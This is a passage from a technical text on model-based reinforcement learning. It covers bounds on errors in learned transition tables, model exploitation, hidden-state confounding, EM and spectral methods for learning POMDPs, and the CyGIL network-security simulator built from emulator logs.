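A similar trade-off applies to planners that use neural networks instead of tables. *HaM-World* (2026) reports results for four control tasks in which the agent makes a new plan at every step. Planning 6 to 14 steps ahead worked best. With 20 steps, returns on three of the tasks were 9% to 86% lower than with the standard six.

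### How far a wrong table can shift a value

Agarwal and colleagues bound the gap between a policy's value in the learned model and its real value. Their bound is a version of the simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, derive the smallest bound that holds for all MDPs. Let δ be the largest total variation distance (half the L1 error) between any true row and its estimate.

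Start both systems in the same state and run the same policy in each. The overlap between their state distributions is the sum, over all states, of the smaller of the two probabilities. It is 1 at the start. Each true row shares at least 1−δ of its probability with the estimated row, so at least that fraction of the overlap survives each step. After t steps the overlap is at least (1−δ)^t. With rewards between 0 and 1, the expected rewards at step t then differ by at most 1−(1−δ)^t. Adding up the discounted differences gives

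Σ γ^t · [1 − (1−δ)^t] = 1/(1−γ) − 1/(1−γ(1−δ)) = γδ / ((1−γ)(1−γ(1−δ))).

The usual proof adds a new error at every step, even for probability that has already gone to the wrong place. It arrives at γδ/(1−γ)², which can exceed the highest possible value. (The version from Agarwal and colleagues is twice as large again.)

| γ | δ | Usual bound | Tight bound | Highest possible value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
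| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 9.0 | 4.7 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 99 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 990 | 91 | 100 |

A two-state example reaches the tight bound. In the real system, the agent stays in the first state forever and receives a reward of 1 at every step. In the learned model, the agent has a probability δ at each step of moving to a second state that gives no reward. The value in the model is 1/(1−γ(1−δ)), as if the discount factor were γ(1−δ) instead of γ.

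The lemma is about a single policy, but one can use it to bound the loss from training in the wrong model. Let π* be the truly best policy and π̂ the best policy in the learned model, and write J and Ĵ for values in the real system and in the model. Then

J(π*) − J(π̂) = [J(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)].

The middle bracket is never positive, because π̂ is the best policy in the model. The other two are each at most the lemma's bound, so the loss is at most twice that bound. The optimiser's curse affects the last bracket, which is the model's overestimate of the trained policy's value. The first bracket concerns a policy that does not depend on the log, so its errors are more likely to cancel out over many logs, as they did for the company's existing mailing policy.

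A model with low prediction error can still plan badly. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compares three trained versions of a neural-network model on a task called TwoRoom. The version with the lowest one-step prediction error was the worst at planning for distant goals, so anyone choosing by that error would have picked the wrong one. The versions also differed in how much past context they used, so prediction accuracy may not explain the difference in planning.

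### When the model reverses a ranking

For choosing a policy, it matters less whether the model's values are right than whether it puts the policies in the right order. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) builds its definition of model exploitation on this. A learned model is exploitable, for a given task and set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

J(π) > J(π′) and Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π).

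π performs better than π′ in the real system but worse in the model. A later section describes an agent that learned to succeed in a model of the game Doom in ways that failed in the game itself.

The paper proves that exploitation is unavoidable if the policy set contains an open subset, meaning some policy that gives every action a positive probability, together with every policy obtained by changing those probabilities slightly. The only exceptions are when the model ranks all policies in the set exactly as the real system does, or when all of them have the same value in the model or in the real system.

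The proof uses the gradient of each of the two values with respect to the policy's action probabilities, which is the direction of adjustment that increases that value fastest. If the two gradients at a policy point in different directions, some small adjustment raises one value and lowers the other. Small steps in that direction and its opposite then give two policies whose values are in opposite orders in the two systems.

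To avoid this, the gradients would have to point the same way at every policy in the open subset where neither is zero. But the paper shows that, because a policy's value is a ratio of two polynomials in its action probabilities, gradients that are aligned throughout even a small region are aligned everywhere, and the two systems then rank all policies identically.

This also applies if we consider only policies within some fixed margin of the best value, or only almost deterministic policies. It does not apply to the set of fully deterministic policies, which is finite. Value iteration returns a policy from that set. If all deterministic policies have different true values, a sufficiently accurate table ranks them correctly, because the simulation lemma guarantees that every value error is smaller than half the smallest gap between true values. The paper leaves open which tasks and finite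 policy sets allow a model that gets some rankings wrong only by introducing or removing ties.

### The safe horizon

Many of these reversals are too small to matter. The paper therefore calls a model ε-exploitable only if both differences in the definition are larger than ε. Adding the two differences and rearranging gives

[J(π) − Ĵ(π)] + [Ĵ(π′) − J(π′)] > 2ε.

At least one bracket must then be larger than ε, which is impossible if the simulation lemma's bound is ε or less. Setting the bound equal to ε and solving for the effective horizon 1/(1−γ) gives the safe horizon, the longest one for which this guarantee holds:

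H = ( 1 + ε + √( (1−ε)² + 4ε/δ ) ) / 2.

For δ = 0.01 and ε = 1, the square root is 20 and H is 11, which corresponds to a discount factor of about 0.91. The highest possible value is also 11, so the tolerance of 1 is about 9% of it.

By the L1 bound from the first section, a row with three possible next states needs about 24,000 tries to guarantee δ = 0.01 with 95% confidence. With a horizon of 100 and the same tolerance, δ must be about 0.0001, which takes some 230 million tries per row. These are worst-case figures, but they show how quickly the required accuracy increases with the horizon.

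Even within the safe horizon, the trained policy can lose more than ε relative to the best policy. This would not count as ε-exploitation if the trained policy's value in the model were only slightly higher than the best policy's. The loss is still at most 2ε, because it cannot exceed twice the simulation lemma's bound.

δ depends on the worst row, so it can be very large when the log lacks a row. Suppose that replacing a worn pump always produces a good one, but the log contains no replacements and the model gives all three outcomes equal probability. The error in that row is 2/3, so the safe horizon for ε = 1 is at most 2.2 steps, even if the other eight rows are perfect. The log also gives no way to measure this error. Pessimistic methods, covered in a later section, try to keep the policy away from such rows instead of requiring every row to be accurate.

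The theorem also doesn't imply that an optimiser will choose either policy in a reversed pair. Training might never produce them, or both might score lower in the model than a third policy that really is the best.

The worst row's error is a poor guide to how serious the reversals are. In the paper's three-state examples with γ = 0.9, one model had a worst-row error of 0.81 but was ε-exploitable only up to ε = 0.66. Another had a smaller error, 0.64, but was ε-exploitable up to ε = 4.35. The theorem's upper bounds on ε for these models are 8.79 and 8.52. A third model blended every row with 30% of a uniform row, which is equivalent to planning with a discount factor of 0.63. It reversed no rankings among the policies compared, although the theorem's upper bound was 5.58.

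These results assume a finite number of states and an agent that can see which state it is in. The paper leaves partially observable problems to future work.

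## Problems with hidden states: recovering transition and observation tables

In the random MDPs of the last section, the errors came from small samples, and a longer log would have reduced them. If the log leaves out part of the state, some errors remain no matter how long the log is. Suppose a waterworks has a backup pump whose fuel line may be clear or partly blocked, and the control panel looks the same either way. Pressing the start button works with probability 0.9 when the line is clear and 0.1 when it is blocked. If both conditions are equally common in a random log, about half of all presses succeed. The standard error falls from 0.05 after 100 presses to 0.005 after 10,000, but the estimate converges to 0.5, which is wrong for both conditions.

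An agent trained with this entry might learn to save the backup pump for floods. If floods wash silt into the fuel line, the agent will press the button only when the line is blocked. The pump then starts one time in ten, instead of one time in two as in the simulator.

Venkatesh and Malikopoulos (2025), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding*, write out what such counts converge to. If x is the recorded part of the state and z the hidden part, the estimated probability of x' after action a approaches

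Σ P(x'|x,z,a) · p(z|x,a),

where the sum runs over the hidden values z. The first factor is a property of the system. The second is how often z was the hidden value when the logging policy took action a in x, so it can change with the policy. The entry is therefore right only for policies that meet the hidden conditions in the same proportions. The network simulator CyGIL, the subject of the next section, uses a table of this kind, with observations in place of states.

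The table can mislead even when the proportions match. It gives every press a 0.5 probability of success, which implies that ten presses will start the pump 99.9% of the time. If the line's condition stays the same during the attempts, the actual figure is 83%. A failed press raises the probability that the line is blocked from 0.5 to 0.9, so the next press has a 0.18 probability of working. A table over observations cannot represent this drop, because the panel looks the same before and after the failure.

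### When the logging policy knows more than the log

Suppose a technician can hear whether the fuel line is clear and presses start only when it is. The success probability calculated from the counts is then 0.9. An agent that cannot hear the difference would find the pump far less reliable than it was in the simulator, even if it encountered clear and blocked lines equally often.

A hidden factor that influences both the action and the outcome is a confounder. *Benchmarks for Reinforcement Learning with Biased Offline Data and Imperfect Simulators* (2024) distinguishes hidden confounding from partial observability. The backup pump's random log has only partial observability, while the technician's log has both problems. Venkatesh and Malikopoulos give the example of medical records in which a doctor chose treatments based partly on unrecorded symptoms. *Pessimism in the Face of Confounders*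 (2022) likewise assumes that the logging policy has access to the hidden state, and gives precision medicine and autonomous driving as real examples.

The same bias can arise when the log is complete but the model omits some of its information. *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that visits a forest and meets a teddy bear or a grizzly bear with equal probability. Hugging earns 1 with the teddy and −0.5 with the grizzly, so always hugging averages 0.25. Running away earns 0. If the recorded agent mostly hugged teddies and ran from grizzlies, a model that predicts reward from the actions alone learns that visiting the forest and hugging earns nearly 1. A planner using this model would choose the forest over staying at home for a reward of 0.6, even though the best policy in the forest averages only 0.5.

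Random actions remove this bias because they do not depend on the hidden state. But Rezende and colleagues caution that in complex environments, reaching interesting states with random actions takes an enormous amount of data, as in the combination lock.

Another remedy is to record whatever determined the action. Suppose clear and blocked lines are equally common, and the technician presses start in 95% of cases with a clear line and 5% of cases with a blocked one. Counting successes over all presses gives a success probability of 0.86. If the technician also records each diagnosis, one can count successes separately for clear and blocked lines, which gives 0.9 and 0.1. Averaging these, weighted by how common each diagnosis is, gives 0.5. This calculation is called backdoor adjustment. It needs some presses in each group, so it fails if the technician never presses start on a blocked line.

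Rezende and colleagues apply the idea to learned models by adding an input, a variable that lies between the agent's internal state and its action. This is practical when the logging policy is a program whose internal variables you can save.

If a log omits the diagnosis, it may fit several explanations. A success rate of 0.9 could mean that the pump starts nine times in ten under all conditions, or that the technician chooses the right moments to start it. *Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding* (2023) gives an example of two environments that fit the same log but have different best actions. Venkatesh and Malikopoulos use other recorded variables as proxies for the hidden one, but they correct only the rewards this way, so their transition table is still an average weighted by the logging policy.

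### Making the model depend on the policy

The right average differs between policies, so one option is to give the model information about the policy. *Policy-conditioned Environment Models are More Generalizable* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) does this with a recurrent network that reads the episode step by step and condenses it into a list of numbers. A second network predicts the next state from the current state, the action and those numbers. During training, a third network predicts the logged actions from the same numbers, which trains the recurrent network to include information about the policy in them. The method beat earlier ones by a large margin on DOPE, a benchmark for estimating a policy's value from logs.

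Chen and colleagues designed it for fully visible states, where one table is correct for every policy. They condition on the policy because a network of limited size cannot be accurate everywhere, so it should concentrate on the situations that policy visits. Hidden states add a stronger reason, but the model can learn how the average varies with the policy only if the log contains several policies. If none of them used the backup pump mainly in floods, the log contains no example of a success rate near 0.1.

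### Expectation-maximisation

A more thorough remedy is to estimate the POMDP itself, with a transition table over the hidden states and an observation table. The agent can then keep a belief, a probability for each hidden state, and update it by Bayes's rule after every observation, as in the calculation for the failed press. Its policy chooses actions based on this belief.

People often estimate the two tables by expectation-maximisation. The version for hidden Markov models, which are POMDPs with a single action, is the Baum–Welch algorithm of 1970. With several actions, it works as follows:

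1. Choose a number of hidden states and fill the tables with starting guesses that differ between states.
2. Go forwards through the log. For each step t and state s, compute α_t(s), the probability of the observations so far together with being in s, given the recorded actions.
3. Go backwards through the log and compute β_t(s), the probability of all later observations if the state at step t is s.
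4. For each step, the probability that the system moved from s to s' is proportional to α_t(s) · T(s'|s,a_t) · O(o_{t+1}|s') · β_{t+1}(s'), where T and O are the current tables.
5. Add up these probabilities over all steps with the same action. This gives fractional counts N(s,a,s'), which one divides by their row totals. Do the same for the observations.
6. Repeat from step 2 with the new tables until the likelihood, the probability of the recorded observations, stops rising.

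Step 5 is ordinary counting with fractional visits. If a failed press came from a blocked line with probability 0.9, it adds 0.9 of a failure to the row for blocked lines and 0.1 to the row for clear ones.

Suppose every episode contains two presses, the line does not change between them, and we know that clear and blocked lines are equally common. In a long log, both presses succeed in 41% of episodes, both fail in 41%, and one of each occurs in 18%. We start by guessing that a press succeeds with probability 0.6 on a clear line and 0.4 on a blocked one. Under these guesses, an episode with two successes has a 69% probability of having had a clear line, and the first round changes the guesses to 0.66 and 0.34. The next four rounds raise the higher guess to 0.74, 0.82, 0.87 and 0.89, approaching the correct value of 0.9. But if both guesses start at 0.5, every episode counts half towards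 each row, and the guesses never change.

No round lowers the likelihood, but the algorithm can stop at a local optimum, where no small change to the tables raises the likelihood even though much better tables exist. Azizzadenesheli, Lazaric and Anandkumar (2016) warn in *Reinforcement Learning of POMDPs using Spectral Methods* that such an optimum can be arbitrarily bad. A common precaution is to run the algorithm from several starting points and keep the result with the highest likelihood. This helps, but does not guarantee a good result.

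Expectation-maximisation can use logs from a policy that reacts to past observations, because the policy's action probabilities drop out of the maximisation, as they did when the state was visible. They do not drop out for the technician's log, because each press is evidence that the line is clear. The model therefore needs another table, giving the technician's action probabilities in each hidden state.

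### Finding hidden states from sequence frequencies

Spectral methods calculate the tables from how often short sequences of observations occur, without searching for a maximum. *Toward Learning POMDPs Beyond Full-Rank Actions and State Observability* (Shaw, Manderson and colleagues, 2026) begins with a Hankel matrix. Each row stands for a history (a past sequence of actions and observations), and each column stands for a test (a possible continuation). Each entry is the probability of all the observations in the history and the test, given that the agent takes the actions in both. The estimate of this probability is the number of times the whole sequence occurs in the log, divided by the number of times its actions occur in that order.

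Once we know the hidden state at the point between history and test, the history gives no further information about the test. The Hankel matrix is therefore a product of two smaller matrices, one linking histories to hidden states and one linking hidden states to tests. It follows that its rank, the number of linearly independent rows, is at most the number of hidden states. For the backup pump, it is enough to use "no press" and "one successful press" as both histories and tests:

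| History | Test: no press | Test: success |
|---|---|---|
| No press | 1 | 0.50 |
| Success | 0.50 | 0.41 |

If there were only one hidden state, with a success probability of 0.5, the last entry would be 0.25 and the second row would be exactly half the first. The entry is 0.41, so there are at least two hidden states.

The next step is to build the same matrix with one extra successful press between history and test. Its first row is 0.50 and 0.41, and its second is 0.41 and 0.365. This matrix times the inverse of the first gives a product whose eigenvalues are the two success probabilities. Eigenvalues are the factors by which a matrix stretches the vectors whose direction it leaves unchanged. Here they solve λ² − λ + 0.09 = 0, so they are 0.9 and 0.1. The calculation uses only the frequencies of one, two and three successes in a row, without a starting guess or knowledge of how common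 each condition is.

In a real log, sampling noise raises the rank of the Hankel matrix above its true value. Shaw and colleagues use a singular value decomposition, which splits the matrix into components of decreasring strength, and drop the components below a threshold. The number of components left is the estimated number of hidden states. From these components they compute an initial vector, a final vector, and an update matrix M^ao for every action a and observation o. The probability of a sequence is the product of the initial vector, the update matrices for each step in order, and the final vector.

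This set of matrices and vectors is a predictive state representation. It defines its state using only observable quantities (*Efficient Learning and Planning with Compressed Predictive States*, 2013), so nobody has to specify the hidden states beforehand. It can be enough for planning. In *Closing the Learning-Planning Loop with Predictive State Representations* (2009), Boots, Siddiqi and Gordon learned one from the actions and observations of a simulated robot with vision and used it to find a near-optimal policy.

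### Recovering the explicit tables

The entries of the update matrices are not themselves probabilities. Each matrix has the form

M^ao = P · O^ao · T^a · P⁻¹,

where T^a is the transition table for action a, O^ao is a diagonal matrix with the probability of observation o in each hidden state, and P is an unknown invertible matrix. P cancels out of every prediction. But without it, one cannot tell which hidden state is which, so one cannot reward an agent for reaching a particular one. Shaw and colleagues find P by adapting tensor decomposition, a technique that Azizzadenesheli and colleagues had used for POMDPs:

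1. Add up M^ao over all observations. The matrices O^ao sum to the identity, which leaves M^a = P · T^a · P⁻¹.
2. Multiply M^ao by the inverse of M^a. The transition table cancels, leaving P · O^ao · P⁻¹. The eigenvalues of this matrix are the observation probabilities, and its eigenvectors are the columns of P, apart from their scale.
3. Two states may have the same probability for one observation, and the eigenvectors are then ambiguous. To avoid this, add up the matrices for all usable actions and all observations with random weights. Two states now share an eigenvalue only if their observation probabilities agree for every usable action.
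4. Rescale the eigenvectors so that the final vector becomes a vector of ones. This turns each M^ao into O^ao · T^a. Its row sums are the observation probabilities, and dividing each row by its sum gives the transition probabilities.

An action is usable in steps 2 and 3 if its transition table has an inverse. The table for resetting a system to a fixed state has no inverse, because the reset erases where the system was. If an action moves the system from each state to a particular next state with probability p, and otherwise leaves it where it is, its table has an inverse for every p below 1 except ½.

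When several states have identical observation probabilities for all usable actions, the method recovers only the probabilities of moving between these groups. The earlier method of Azizzadenesheli and colleagues is more restrictive and, in its basic form, needs more possible observations than hidden states. But it has error bounds for finite logs, which shrink in proportion to 1/√N(a), where N(a) is the number of times action a appears in the log. The recovery theorem of Shaw and colleagues applies in the limit of infinite data.

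### Which logs spectral methods can use

The Hankel estimate assumes that the actions in a sequence do not depend on the observations in it. If an operator presses start a second time only after a failure, every recorded pair of presses begins with a failure. The estimated probability of two successes is then 0 (the true value is 0.41), and the estimated probability of a failure followed by a success is 0.18 (the true value is 0.09).

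Shaw and colleagues therefore use a memoryless logging policy that chooses actions uniformly at random. Data from some other policies can be reweighted by dividing each sequence's count by the probability that the policy would choose its actions. For this method they cite *Learning Predictive State Representations Using Non-Blind Policies* (Bowling, McCracken and colleagues, 2006). Reweighting can't help with the operator above, who never presses again after a success, because the log contains no sequences in which that happens.

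Data from the trained policy is harder to use for improving the model, because a policy that acts on beliefs depends on the whole history. Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2021) point out in *Sublinear Regret for Learning POMDPs* that the spectral method cannot use such data. Their algorithm alternates between exploration phases, which supply the data for estimation, and phases in which the agent acts on its current estimates. Expectation-maximisation could use data from both kinds of phase.

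Random actions must also keep reaching every hidden state. Shaw and colleagues use one long log without restarts, so if the system gets trapped in some of its states, the method learns only those states. If the fuel line stayed blocked throughout, the log would look like that of a pump whose success probability is always 0.1.

Rare states are also hard to detect. The determinant of the two-by-two matrix above is zero if there is only one hidden state. If a fraction w of episodes have a clear line, the determinant is w(1−w) · 0.8², which is 0.16 for w = 0.5 but 0.006 for w = 0.01. In a short log, one could easily mistake the smaller value for noise.

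### Experiments on three small problems

Shaw and colleagues tested their method on Tiger, T-Maze and Sense-Float-Reset. In Tiger, the agent has to open one of two doors. A tiger is behind one of them, and listening gives a noisy hint about which. In T-Maze, a sign at the start, which is right 95% of the time, shows which way to turn at a later junction, so the agent has to remember it until then. Sense-Float-Reset has three or four states in a row. "Float" moves the system randomly along the row and always gives the same reading. "Reset" returns it to the left end, and "sense" leaves it in place. Both reveal whether it was at the left end beforehand.

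Across 100 random seeds, the estimated observation tables and transition probabilities between groups of states converged towards the true values as the logs grew. Expectation-maximisation, given the number of states from the spectral method, consistently produced incorrect tables that still predicted future observations correctly. Checking its predictions on new data from the same system would not have revealed the error.

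A single planning algorithm earned roughly the same reward with the true POMDP, the predictive state representation and the recovered tables. When the log includes the rewards, recovering explicit tables therefore gives no clear advantage for planning.

The tables were useful when Shaw and colleagues chose a new goal after learning. In a three-state hallway with noisy readings, the agent had to stay in the middle, but both readings that occurred there also occurred at the ends. A reward based on readings led the planner to reset the system unnecessarily. Rewarding the hidden state with the most uncertain readings produced the right behaviour, but only with enough data to learn accurate transition tables. In a second hallway, where the readings did identify the middle, rewarding them worked better than rewarding the state when data were scarce.

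In further experiments on T-Maze, the problem quickly gets harder. The results below are averages over 20 logs of 10 million steps, with histories of up to four steps and tests of up to three. The threshold is the minimum strength, relative to the strongest component, for a component to count as a hidden state.

| True states | States found, threshold 0.1 | Threshold 0.01 | Threshold 0.001 | L1 error of observation table (threshold 0.01) |
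|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 20 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 20 | 0.077 |
| 8 | 6 | 8 | 20 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 7 | 10 | 20 | 0.29 |
| 12 | 8 | 14 | 20 | 1.7 |
| 14 | 9 | 20 | 20 | none |

The method computed at most 20 components, so an entry of 20 means that it counted noise as hidden states until it reached that limit. The errors include only runs that found the right number of states, and no run did so with 14 states. The high average error for eight states probably reflects a few very bad runs, since the standard deviation was 1.5.

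Longer histories and tests can separate more states, but the Hankel matrix grows exponentially with their length. For million-step logs, counting the sequences took 16 seconds on Tiger, compared with 4 seconds for expectation-maximisation. On the four-state version of Sense-Float-Reset, counting took 83 seconds and expectation-maximisation took 350.

### Two systems that no experiment can tell apart

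Sometimes no method can recover more than groups of states. Shaw and colleagues prove this with a three-state version of Sense-Float-Reset in which "float" has new transition probabilities and the log contains no rewards. They convert it into a second POMDP with the same observations but different transitions. The rows below list the probabilities of moving to states 1, 2 and 3, where state 1 is the left end.

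| "Float" from | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 0.40 / 0.50 / 0.10 | 0.40 / 0.07 / 0.53 |
| State 2 | 0.50 / 0.10 / 0.40 | 0 / 0.47 / 0.53 |
| State 3 | 0 / 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.475 / 0.40 / 0.13 |

States 2 and 3 give the same readings for every action, so an experimenter can tell only whether the system is at the left end. If both systems start there and float twice, the first is back at the left end with probability 0.4 · 0.4 + 0.5 · 0.5 = 0.41. In the second, where the way back is through state 3, the probability is 0.4 · 0.4 + 0.526 · 0.475 = 0.41. After three floats, it is 0.314 in both. Shaw and colleagues show that every sequence of actions gives the same distribution of observations in the two systems, so an experimenter could not tell them apart even from an infinite log with perfect coverage.

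If the reward depends only on actions and observations, this ambiguity is harmless, because every policy earns the same reward in both systems. But it matters if someone later rewards the agent for being in state 2, since one float from the left end reaches that state with probability 0.50 in the first system and 0.07 in the second.

### When a good likelihood means correct tables

Zhang, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *From Likelihood Convergence to Parameter Convergence in POMDPs*, identify conditions that rule out such ambiguities. Consider estimated tables whose log-likelihood is at most G below that of the true tables. For a sufficiently long log of n steps, with probability at least 1−δ, the total absolute error in each table is at most

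C · √( (G + 2d · ln(2Yn) + 2 · ln(4/δ) + 2) / n ),

once the hidden states are numbered in the same order. Y is the number of possible observations, d is the number of free probabilities in the model, and C depends on the system and the logging policy. For fixed G, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, as it does when one can count visible states.

The result covers tables from any method. The maximum-likelihood tables satisfy it with G = 0, because by definition the true tables cannot have a higher likelihood. For expectation-maximisation, G is usually unknown, because the run may have stopped at a local optimum and we can't compute the likelihood of the true tables without knowing them, so we can't use the theorem to certify a particular run.

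In the basic version of the theorem, the logging policy chooses actions from the current observation and gives every action at least some minimum probability. The hidden states must keep recurring, and every action's transition table must be invertible, although Zhang and colleagues show how to relax the invertibility requirement. The observation table must have full rank, meaning that different beliefs about the hidden state always predict different observations. This requires at least as many possible observations as hidden states.

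The failures of expectation-maximisation in Shaw and colleagues' experiments do not contradict the theorem, which assumes that every transition table has an inverse. Resetting the system in Sense-Float-Reset or opening a door in Tiger erases the previous state, so the transition tables for those actions have no inverse.

When there are more hidden states than observations, some sequence of several actions must distinguish the states, and the logging policy must try that sequence often enough. Any two states must still differ in their immediate observations. These conditions do not guarantee efficient learning. Zhang and colleagues construct systems that meet them but still require exponentially more observations as the number of hidden states grows, because past observations barely distinguish some of the states. They exclude such systems by also requiring past observations to reflect differences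 between hidden states strongly enough.

Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a near-optimal policy over an unlimited horizon requires accurate tables. Even correct tables do not show which hidden state is the blocked fuel line, so applying a reward defined for blocked lines requires recognising that state by a known signature, such as a low rate of successful starts. Recording the true state while collecting the log avoids this problem and reduces the estimation to ordinary counting. A later section describes this approach for industrial intrusion response.

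## A network simulator counted from logs: CyGIL

CyGIL, the Cyber Gym for Intelligent Learning, is a testbed from Defence Research and Development Canada for training agents to attack or defend computer networks. Its developers want automated attackers to help organisations find weak points in their networks and to give human defenders something to practise against. One part of the testbed, CyGIL-E, is an emulator made of networked virtual machines, where the agent uses the same tools as human security testers. It is realistic but slow. Li, Fayad and Taylor (2021) report in *CyGIL* that on a network of nine machines, some actions took up to two minutes and an episode took 20 to 30 minutes.

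*Unified Emulation-Simulation Training Environment for Autonomous Cyber Agents* (Li, El Rami and colleagues, 2023) added CyGIL-S, a fast simulator that consists of counts of what happened in the emulator. In the test task, the agent starts with control of one machine and has to reach the network's central server. It chooses among 16 actions, and an episode ends when it succeeds or after 80 steps. The agent gains 100 for reaching the server. For each action, it loses 1 for every machine that carries the action out, or 8 if it has not yet gathered the information that the action needs. The best course of action takes six steps. If everything works the first time, it earns 92 rather than 94, because some steps run on several machines at once.

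### Counting observations instead of states

Nobody can write down the full state of a network, so Li and colleagues count transitions between the agent's observations instead of between states. The log is a list of triples (o, a, o'), where o is an observation, a is an action and o' is the next observation. They estimate each transition probability as the usual fraction, N(o,a,o') / N(o,a).

The observation is an array with one row for each machine and one for the whole network. Most entries only record whether the agent has found a particular kind of information. Findings accumulate during an episode, so the array also serves as a partial memory. The table still averages over anything the array leaves out, as in the backup-pump example.

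The program that builds the simulator treats observations and actions as labels, so it needs no changes for a new network. It also keeps every action distinct, whereas many hand-built simulators offer a single "discover" action in place of the more than ten ways of exploring a network that a human tester may choose between. An agent trained on such abstract actions can't operate the real tools.

The drawback is a very sparse table. Ten rows of ten yes-or-no entries would allow 2^100 observations, or about 10^30. Few of these can occur in practice, but an agent in the simulator still often picks an action that the log does not contain for its current observation.

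### What an untried action does

For a pair with no data in the log, CyGIL-S returns the single most likely next observation, which has to come from knowledge of the domain. For an attacking agent, the observation usually stays the same, because most actions cannot run in most situations. The agent still receives a penalty for the attempt, often the higher one of 8.

A simplified version of the task shows how this compares with other defaults. Suppose the log contains a six-step route to the server on which every action works and carries a penalty of 1, so the route is worth 94. At every observation on the route, the agent could also take one untried action. The table gives the value of taking the untried action once at the start and then acting optimally in the simulator. It also gives this value for a log that never reaches the server, in which the agent can only repeat harmless actions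 for 80 steps and lose 80. Each cell lists the value for an untried action with a penalty of 1, then for one with a penalty of 8.

| Default for the untried action | Log contains the route (worth 94) | Log never reaches the server (worth −80) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 93 / 86 | −80 / −87 |
| All zeros | −1 / −8 | −1 / −8 |
| Uniform over logged observations | 96.75 / 89 | −80 / −87 |

If an untried action changes nothing, it only wastes a step, so it is never better than the known route. The higher penalty matters when there is no known route. With a penalty of 1, the agent would be indifferent between logged and untried actions, while with a penalty of 8 it prefers the logged ones. Li and colleagues describe this effect in their training runs, where the penalties pushed the agent back towards situations the log covered.

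In a simulator, the all-zero row that Xiao and colleagues use amounts to ending the episode. Ending it is a poor result for an agent that could otherwise earn 94, but much better than losing 80. An agent trained on an incomplete log would therefore learn to leave the logged region as quickly as possible.

*Optimal Uniform OPE and Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning* uses a uniform row, which gives an untried action the same probability of leading to each state. Here, that turns the action into a jump to a random point on the route, possibly the server itself. If the jump carries a penalty of 1, the best policy in the simulator is to keep jumping until it lands within three steps of the server. A penalty of 8 prevents this only because the total penalty along the known route is so low. If each logged action worked one time in four, the route would be worth 76 and jumping would be worth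 80.8, even with the penalty of 8. Spreading the row over all 10^30 possible observations would instead discourage jumping, because almost every jump would end somewhere without any data.

Methods with theoretical guarantees often use a uniform row but add a penalty. Chi and colleagues describe one for rewards between 0 and 1 that subtracts at least 1/(1−γ) from the value of an untried action. No action can be worth more than that, and the method replaces negative results with 0, so the row's contents do not matter. *Exact Fast Batch Simulation for Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates another method, for episodes of fixed length, that penalizes a state-action pair with N visits in proportion to 1/√N. The method gives an untried pair a uniform row, a reward of zero and the same penalty as a pair with one visit.

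CyGIL-S needs no such penalty because staying in the same state reduces the reward in its task. The default of "nothing changes" becomes too optimistic in tasks where staying in a good state is rewarded. For example, if the logs contained no case of anyone servicing a good pump, the default would imply that servicing always keeps the pump good, and the trained policy would service it every morning.

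Li and colleagues caution that "nothing changes" is not the normal outcome for a defending agent. An intruder keeps advancing whatever the defender does. If the simulator left everything unchanged after an untried response, that response would stop the intruder for a step, and the defender could learn to hold off an attack with actions missing from the logs. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2026) warns more generally that an agent that learns from simulator artefacts may do very well in the simulator but behave poorly and unpredictably in the real world.

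The default can be wrong even for an attacker. If an untried action would open a shorter route, the simulator omits that route, and an agent trained there cannot find it. The agent can still improve on the logged episodes by combining parts of them. If one episode is fast only up to the halfway point and another is fast only after it, the simulator contains a fast route that neither episode followed.

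### Random play and the log of a learning agent

Li and colleagues call a simulator sufficient if an agent trained in it reaches the optimal policy. They built simulators from three kinds of log:

| Source of the log | Sufficient? |
|---|---|
| Ten days of random play | No |
| One training session of a DQN agent | Yes |
| One training session of a PPO agent | Yes |

DQN and PPO are standard learning algorithms. DQN estimates the value of each action, and PPO adjusts the policy's action probabilities directly.

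In a sufficient simulator, DQN trained in 17 minutes on average, PPO in 26 minutes, and C51, a relative of DQN that predicts the whole distribution of returns, in just under 6 minutes. Li and colleagues put training in the emulator at 7 to 20 days, depending on the algorithm. But collecting a sufficient log took about as long as training an agent in the emulator, so the simulator saved time only after the first agent, when the researchers wanted to compare algorithms or change the reward.

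The paper does not give the number of random episodes, but it reports that a later run in the same emulator logged a little over 8,000 steps in 35.5 hours. At that rate, ten days would yield roughly 54,000 steps, or about 680 episodes of 80 steps.

Whether this is enough to reach the server depends heavily on how reliable the actions are. Suppose the agent needs six particular actions in order, and a wrong action only wastes a step. If the right action always worked, random play would reach the server in 38% of episodes. If it worked one time in four, random play would succeed about once in 600 episodes, or about once in ten days. This is far easier than a combination lock, where a single mistake ends the attempt, but the log would still contain very little data on the last steps. Li and colleagues report relatively low success rates in the 2021 version of the task, especially for moving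 to another machine.

A learning agent's log has a different distribution. The early episodes are almost random, and the later ones stay close to the best route, so the rows that the best policy uses receive many visits. Chi and colleagues explain why this can be enough. When the logging policy resembles the best policy, the poorly sampled actions are mostly bad ones, and a method that avoids them loses little. For their penalised method, the number of samples required is about

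S · C / ((1−γ)³ε²),

leaving out logarithmic factors, where C is the concentrability coefficient of the best policy. This can be far below S²A, the number of entries in the transition table, so the method can find a good policy even when most of the table is wrong.

The comparison in CyGIL is less informative than it looks, however. By the end of a complete training session, the agent has already found the best course of action in the emulator, so the session's log contains the solution many times. If a simulator built by counting transitions in this log can reproduce the solution, that is a useful check on the counting, but it doesn't show how much data is needed when no one has solved the task yet.

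### Training, transferring and recounting

Li and colleagues address this question with a loop that moves back and forth between the emulator and the simulator:

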